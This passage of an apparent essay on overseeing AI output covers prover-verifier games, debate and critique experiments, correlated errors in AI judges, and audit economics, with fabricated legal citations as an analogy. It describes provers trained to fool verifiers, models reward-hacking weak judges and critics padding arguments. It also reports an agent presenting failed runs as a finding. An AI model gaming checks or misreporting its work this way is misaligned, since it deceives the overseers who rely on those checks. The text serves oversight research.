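Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if that part stays hard, but the Dafny results support their conclusion. Some claims can't be stated formally at all. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains that TLA+, a language for describing software designs, can't express every property an engineer might care about. Nobody has a formal definition of when a court opinion supports an argument, so a kernel could not have helped the judge in *Leiske*.

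### Training a model to be checkable

When nobody can write a formal statement, developers can still train a model to explain its answers in ways that make mistakes easier to see. The best-known experiment is in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024). They used models from the GPT-4 family and school maths problems whose answers they already knew.

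A *prover-verifier game* has two players. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, a much weaker model, scores how likely each one is to be right. Ideally the verifier accepts every solution from an honest prover, which researchers call *completeness*, and rejects every wrong solution, however hard a prover tries to disguise it, which they call *soundness*. The training went in rounds:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
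2. They trained the prover, telling it at random to be "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earned points for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and a sneaky prover for incorrect ones.
3. They added the new solutions, including wrong ones that had fooled the verifier, to the training examples, and trained a new verifier from the same starting point.

The reward was based on the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If a correct solution scored 2 points above average, a helpful prover gained 2 points and a sneaky one lost 2. The reverse was true for an incorrect solution with the same score. Either prover lost 1 point for any solution that scored at or below average, so there was no benefit in giving a correct solution that didn't convince the verifier.

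To see whether this helped people, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. They also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors judged them slowly and badly. After several rounds of the game, the helpful prover was much more accurate than the original model, and the contractors judged its solutions about as well as they judged the original model's. It was still less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*.

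The verifiers also became harder to fool. The researchers attacked them with new provers trained only to deceive. After the first round, no attack succeeded within the allowed 8,000 training steps against a verifier trained with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Some attacks on a verifier ten times smaller worked until the fourth round. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and a very small one made the training unstable.

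School maths is an easy case because the researchers already had the right answers when training both players. For a legal argument or a research report, somebody would first have to supply the right answers.

A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), tries to reduce this loss of accuracy, or "legibility tax", by using two models. The first finds the answer in whatever way works best, and the second rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The first model can therefore stay as accurate as before. If its answer is wrong, a faithful rewrite should make the mistake easier to find.

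In another approach, the verifier checks every answer while the model is in use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes *Self-Proving Models*, a paper by Amit and colleagues in which a model must prove its answers to a fixed, hand-written verifier. The verifier must reject wrong answers from every possible prover, so users can rely on an accepted answer without trusting the model. People can write such a verifier only for problems where they can specify exactly what counts as a valid answer.

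### Who runs the check

Hundreds of lawyers did not look up cases they cited, although looking up a case takes about three minutes. Making a check quick is therefore only part of the solution. The check also has to run automatically, or someone has to have a reason to run it.

Supplying quotations with links would make citations cheaper to check, but many lawyers would still rationally skip the check. In the earlier example, reading 20 cited cases cost a lawyer $1,600. If an AI tool supplied the exact passages and each took two minutes to judge, the cost would fall to $200. With the same odds as before, checking would save the lawyer money if getting caught cost more than $4,000, instead of $32,000. But $4,000 is still twice the median total fine in Rodriguez's tables.

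Proof systems avoid this problem because nobody has to remember to run the kernel. Chaudhuri and colleagues accept a proof only if the kernel has checked it against the approved specification. In an internal audit, Vempaty and colleagues found that about 27% of the components that had passed their verifier did not refer to the specification at all. They now test every component for this automatically before release, and the test takes less than a hundredth of a second.

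AI research tools could check quotations in the same way, by searching the linked page for the quoted words and withholding any statement whose quotation is not there. As with linked cases in court filings, the tool would itself have to fetch the page, because a model can invent the text as well as the citation.

After the automatic checks, a person still has to judge relevance. In court, an opponent may have a reason to do this. A manager who receives a research report from an AI system usually has no opponent, and may be as busy as the lawyers who filed invented cases. The same applies to the person who approves a formal specification. Signing off on 26,000 lines without reading them is much like what LoDuca did when he signed the *Mata* brief after reading it for flow.

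### Whether models learn to pass the check

A common objection is that producers will optimise for whatever gets checked. If a tool rewards working links, models will produce them, but the statements attached to those links may be no better than before.

In the *Better Call Reward* audit, a model trained with rewards for citing cases produced case names that all passed a format check, whether or not the cases were real. Kirchner and colleagues tested the problem directly by rewarding a prover only for convincing the verifier. They counted this attack as successful when fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct, and it succeeded against the smaller verifiers in the early rounds. As training went on, the wrong solutions went from having several obvious errors to being mostly sound with a single flaw. Contractors seemed to miss more of the later ones, though that finding came from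 a pilot study with design problems.

Onweller and colleagues' results are weaker evidence. Their models were much better at finding relevant pages than at describing them accurately. Optimising for links would produce this gap, but finding a relevant page is also an easier task.

Retrying is riskier when the checker passes wrong answers more often. Suppose each new way of presenting a wrong answer has an independent 5% chance of passing. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the chance per attempt were one in a million, it would be only about one in 50,000 after 20 attempts. Kleppmann can therefore let a model retry a proof any number of times, but a developer who lets a model retry against a language-model judge is partly selecting for wrong answers that the judge accepts.

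With proofs, the risk shifts to the formal statement. A model that writes both the statement and the proof can succeed by choosing a statement that is easy to prove, whether or not anyone intended this. The obvious defence is to keep the statement out of the prover's control. In the Signal project, people guide the agent that writes the specification, and the proving agents must use the approved version. In Anthropic's project, the statements came from existing tests.

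The check is therefore worth keeping despite the objection, although passing it does not prove that the work does everything people want. A model that optimises against the kernel in Anthropic's project produces libraries that do not crash under the stated conditions, which is still useful. A model that optimises for exact quotations quotes real sources, though some may not support the point, as can happen when lawyers replace invented cases with real ones.

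Developers can find out how much a quick check misses by doing the slow check on a random sample that the model cannot predict. If 30% of a report's cited statements lack support, a person who reads the sources for ten of them has a 97% chance of finding at least one unsupported statement. At 16 minutes per statement, that takes less than three hours. If only 5% lack support, checking ten gives a 40% chance. To have a 90% chance, the person would have to check about 45 statements, which would take 12 hours.

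## Overseeing claims that stay costly to check

Some claims take a lot of work to verify even when they come with exact quotations and links. Suppose an AI system reads a manufacturer's test records and concludes that a valve is safe. Checking that conclusion would take an engineer 100 hours at $300 an hour, or $30,000. If 5% of such conclusions are false, by the earlier formula the check is worth its cost only when *d* × *S*, the chance of detection times the loss, exceeds $600,000.

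### Penalties, certificates and audits

If one false conclusion in ten comes to light, the loss has to be more than $6 million to deter people from signing without checking. That is over fifty times the total of about $110,000 in *Couvrette*, and few people could pay it. An engineer with savings of $200,000 can't lose more than that to a fine. If 5% of conclusions are false and 10% of those come to light, the engineer's expected loss from signing without checking is at most $1,000, however large the fine. A professional can also lose a licence, which may be worth more than any savings, but only once. Companies can pay more, though the employee who skips the check usually doesn't pay any of it.

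Certificates also become weaker. A lawyer can look up all 20 cases in a brief in an hour and truthfully certify having done so. Nobody can truthfully certify having verified the valve conclusion without spending the $30,000, so people will sign only something vaguer, such as a statement that they read the report and saw no reason to doubt it. LoDuca could truthfully have signed a statement like that about the *Mata* brief. A certificate would be more useful if it listed what the signer did, such as which test results they recalculated. But proving the conclusion itself false would still take a challenger the 100 hours of work.

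Random audits cost less because they check only some of the claims. Suppose the manufacturer receives 200 such reports a year, ten of them false. Checking them all would cost $6 million. Auditing ten at random would cost $300,000 and have about a 41% chance of catching at least one false report. If all ten pass, the manufacturer has learned little, because a system with an error rate of 26% would still pass ten audits in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out an error rate above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 audits without a failure and cost $1.77 million, while looking up 59 citations costs less than $900.

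The audits don't deter much either. Each report has a 5% chance of inspection, so if nothing else would expose a false report, the loss from being caught would have to exceed $12 million for checking to be worth its cost.

Auditing makes more sense when one system wrote all the reports. A single false report may reveal a fault that affects many others, and the manufacturer can then fix the system or stop using it. Catching one careless lawyer, by contrast, reveals little about other lawyers. The manufacturer can also focus on the reports where mistakes would do the most harm. If 20 of the 200 reports concern parts whose failure could kill someone, checking all 20 costs $600,000, although that gives no estimate of the error rate in the other 180.

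AI systems might also make the check cheaper. If an assistant cut the engineer's work from 100 hours to ten but exposed only half of the false conclusions, checking would pay once *d* × *S* exceeded $120,000 instead of $600,000. Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for ways to give this kind of help to supervisors who cannot easily evaluate an AI system's work unaided. Two of the main methods are debate, in which two models argue before a judge, and critique, in which a model points out flaws for a person to confirm.

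### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game with these steps:

1. Two models receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge, who may know much less than they do, reads the exchange and decides which model said the most useful true things.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses.

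One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how this can turn a slow check into a quick one. Suppose a model claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. Counting them by hand would take far too long. The model must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to its total, so at least one of them is wrong. Its opponent picks a wrong half, and the model splits it the same way. After at most 20 rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, and the judge checks that number.

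A judge who can do only quick calculations can, working alone, confirm answers that come with a short proof. Irving and colleagues showed that, in theory, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger, if both debaters play perfectly. Whether debate works with real models and human judges depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

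### The early debate experiments

Their own experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program they had trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters saw the whole picture, one naming the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The honest debater won 88.9% of six-pixel games when the liar had to name a digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the game.

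Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate between language models. Two models that had read a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it over three rounds. The judge had not read the story but could see which quotations a program had matched to the text. For comparison, the study also tested what researchers call *consultancy*, in which a single model argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, while the judge asked it questions.

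| Experiment | Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, four pixels | Image classifier | 48.2% | Not tested | 85.2% |
| Irving and colleagues, six pixels | Image classifier | 59.4% | Not tested | 88.9% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, but less accurate when a lone adviser's arguments were selected the same way. This is a good reason to have an opponent argue against the adviser.

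Much of the benefit may have come from the debaters quoting a text that the judge had not seen. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also beat the judge answering alone when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, but it helped little or not at all when the judge and debaters had the same information. The engineer with the valve report is somewhere between these two cases, because the test records are available but take 100 hours to read. Debaters who quoted the decisive pages would help, as long as software confirmed the quotations.

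Consultancy had another weakness. When the adviser in the 2024 study could choose which answer to defend, judges believed it as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one.

### Critique

A critic has a simpler job than a debater. It reads a question and an answer, quotes the parts of the answer that look wrong and explains why. A person then decides which comments are right. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained such a critic at OpenAI from a GPT-4-family model. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers used the rankings to train the critic.

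Human reviewers took a median of about 50 minutes to critique one piece of code. They had a median of five years' Python experience but caught far fewer of the planted bugs than the models did. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it did this less often than the critic alone, and they wrote more complete reviews than people working without it. They often deleted the critic's comments but only occasionally added their own, so they were likely to overlook any flaw the critic missed.

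The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had picked out, but the result does show that the first human check had missed many real faults. People also had to read the roughly three-quarters of the critic's reports that led to no such change.

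### What the experiments of 2026 found

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) combined the two methods. One model wrote a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit without them.

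The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the share of cases in which the judge checked the solution itself fell by tens of percentage points when the judge had the critic's assessment. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a user could test for both problems beforehand.

People may gain more from debate than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, there was no real change (51.3% to 48.8%). Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell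 from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The human result supports debate less than the title suggests. Guessing would be right half the time, and after the debate people still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time. A weighted vote among several people did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, but it uses more of the human time that debate is supposed to save.

Weak judges may do better when advisers cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. With the cooperative procedure, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average, while two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These results come from a single pair of advisers.

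All of these experiments used finished models, but developers would also like to use debate in training, where a model can learn over many attempts what its judge will wrongly accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, its approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. When a critic also argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy with the critic was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for answers they knew to be correct.

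The difference at the peak is small. The judge's steadiness matters more, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers penalised it for exceeding a word limit of at most 150.

### Debate and litigation

A lawsuit works much like a debate, with two sides who benefit from exposing each other's errors and a judge who knows less about the facts than either. Irving and colleagues call legal argument a useful analogy and suggest studying when it succeeds or fails in reaching the truth. Fabricated citations are a discouraging example because in *Nuvola* and *Landberg*, opponents with a strong incentive to find them read the briefs and missed them.

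The comparison with lawyers is unfair to AI debate. A lawyer checks what the client will pay for, while a program can look up every citation in every brief at little cost. Lawyers also have other ways to win, and may not care about a point that affects only another party. In the debate game, which training repeats many times, a model wins by proving even one of its opponent's arguments false, so it has a reason to examine minor points that lawyers ignore.

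Irving and colleagues add that their debaters choose what to argue and may agree with each other, whereas a lawyer has to defend the client's side. Most of the early experiments were closer to a court than to their proposal in this respect, because the researchers assigned one debater a wrong answer.

The courts' experience does apply in other ways. The weaker judges in the study by Elasky and colleagues checked less once a critic had spoken, much as lawyers did when a respected colleague had already approved a brief. A second opinion helps only if somebody still checks the evidence. The judge also needs evidence that neither side controls. A court can consult a case database, and the judges in Khan's experiment could rely on software to confirm quotations. If the manufacturer's test records are false and both debaters work only from those records, their debate will not show that the valve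 is unsafe.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the primes example, the opponent can always tell which half of the count is wrong, but in many real arguments the opponent can't locate the error. Suppose the case for the valve has 100 plausible steps, one of which is flawed. The opponent is sure that the conclusion is false, perhaps because similar valves have failed, but can't tell which step is flawed. If the judge examines only one step, chosen by the opponent, there is a 1% chance that it's the flawed one. In the other 99% of debates, the judge sees a sound step and accepts the false conclusion.

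Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) cites a December 2020 AI Alignment Forum post with that title. The problem can arise even when the debater is honest, because the model that wrote the 100 steps may be unable to locate the flaw either. Letting the opponent challenge ten steps raises the chance of finding the flaw only to 10%, and examining all 100 would mean doing the whole check after all.

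Part of the problem is how much work the honest side must do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original scheme assumed an honest debater could carry out exponentially many steps, which soon exceeds what any computer can do. They designed versions in which the honest side needs far fewer steps, even against a dishonest opponent with exponentially more computing power. Elasky and colleagues say that a later proposal, prover-estimator debate, directly targets obfuscated arguments, but they did not test it. These results concern idealised players, and short debates over questions with known answers can't show how often real models would produce obfuscated arguments.

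Fabricated citations are easy to locate. An opponent who suspects that a brief cites an invented case can look up 20 citations in an hour and name the false one. Misrepresented cases are harder to identify, but the opponent can still point to a particular opinion and sentence. The court record therefore contains little evidence about errors that have no obvious location.

### Checkers that share the producer's errors

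Debate and critique also depend on the second model noticing what the first got wrong. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of true-or-false questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A standard measure of how similar their errors are compares the observed agreement with this chance level:

*k* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

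If the two models actually agree on 91% of the questions, *k* is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of them. Suppose the second model checks the first by flagging every answer it disagrees with. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong. An equally accurate checker with unrelated errors would flag 90 of those, while this one flags 45.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that models assign to their answers. They had nine models judge 39 others' answers to difficult exam questions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own (average correlation 0.84). Some of this arises because better models are also more alike, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the judges' correlations still ranged from 0.35 to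 0.65.

One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Choosing a judge from another developer does not fully solve this, because judges also favoured similar models outside their own family. Goel and colleagues also found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If this trend continues, a second model will add less protection as errors also become harder for people to spot.

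Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce models' tendency to favour their own output and sometimes increased it.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's work. Hong reported in November that none met the standard the group expects of its employees. A manager who had let those models grade themselves could have accepted work that the staff would have sent back.

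*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from the previous month of a mistake such a manager might miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the report would see a plausible result and a correct percentage. To find the mistake, a checker would have to examine how the experiment was set up, and another copy of the same model could easily misread the failures in the same way.

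Using different kinds of checker should help. When Carro and colleagues had identical AI judges discuss a question, judges in the minority switched from the right answer to the wrong one more often than from wrong to right. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. People differ from a model even more than other models do, and a person who checks a critic's comments against the records gives some protection that a second copy of the model can't.

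### Whether the lesson of the courts carries over

A pessimist could argue from the court record that if lawyers skip a three-minute check, nobody will do a 100-hour one. But one could answer that claims that take a long time to check usually concern something important, and that organisations employ people to review them.

Courts have recorded more than 2,000 matters in which people skipped an easy check. But nobody knows how many filers do check, so the record shows only that some people skip easy checks, not that most do.

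The argument is weaker when it moves from cheap checks to costly ones. The formula makes the valve check 2,000 times less attractive than a $15 citation lookup only if everything else is equal. Suppose a false conclusion about the valve would cost the manufacturer $20 million in recalls and lawsuits, and half of such errors come to light. Then *d* × *S* is $10 million, well above the required $600,000, so the check is clearly worth paying for. Someone could sensibly pay for it and still not look up a citation in the covering letter.

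A better reason for pessimism is that some of the reasons people skip checks have little to do with price. Some lawyers did not know that chatbots invent cases, and others assumed that a colleague had checked. People can make both mistakes when a check costs $30,000, and higher stakes don't correct them. An engineer who believes that the system never misreads test records has no reason to spend even an hour checking them.

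The optimist's first premise, that people take more care when more is at stake, holds only if the person who decides whether to check also bears the loss. A manufacturer that would pay for a recall has a reason to check, but a consultant who has already been paid may not. False citations have also appeared where the stakes were high, in a criminal appeal, *State v. Smith*, and in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion concerning a large bankruptcy. But these examples were chosen because they are failures, so they can't show that lawyers are no more careful in important cases than in trivial ones.

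Dedicated reviewers solve the problem of everyone leaving the check to someone else, but they don't catch everything. OpenAI's contractors had the job of finding errors in code and still missed many planted bugs. Epoch's experience is more encouraging, since its staff graded the work against a detailed standard and noticed that the 22% of empty runs came from a faulty setup. Both groups did the check, unlike many of the sanctioned lawyers, but they were taking part in research where reviewing was the whole task.

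Many users of AI systems have no such reviewers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that in ordinary use one person decides whether to accept one model's answer, which is the structure of consultancy. Judges in consultancy gained much less than judges of a debate in Khan's experiment, and nothing measurable in Carro's. The optimist's argument therefore applies to a safety review with its own staff and budget, but much less to a manager reading an AI-written report alone.

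A large check has one advantage over a small one because people notice more easily when it hasn't been done. A manager who approved $30,000 for an engineer's review will ask to see it, but nobody asks a lawyer for the results of a three-minute database search. When Butler Snow hired another firm to review its earlier filings, the checking became a project with a client and a bill, and it got done. But Butler Snow hired that firm only after a court had found the invented cases, so the example shows that organisations can arrange a large check, not that they will do so in time.

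An organisation could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the work they receive, as OpenAI's contractors did with code. It would already know the right answers, so it would not need another $30,000 check for each report. If it planted 20 errors in a year and the reviewers found ten, their true detection rate would probably be between 27% and 73%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to distinguish a working review from one that catches almost nothing. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's real ones, and McAleese and colleagues warn that the bugs their contractors inserted were quite different from the mistakes models make on their own.
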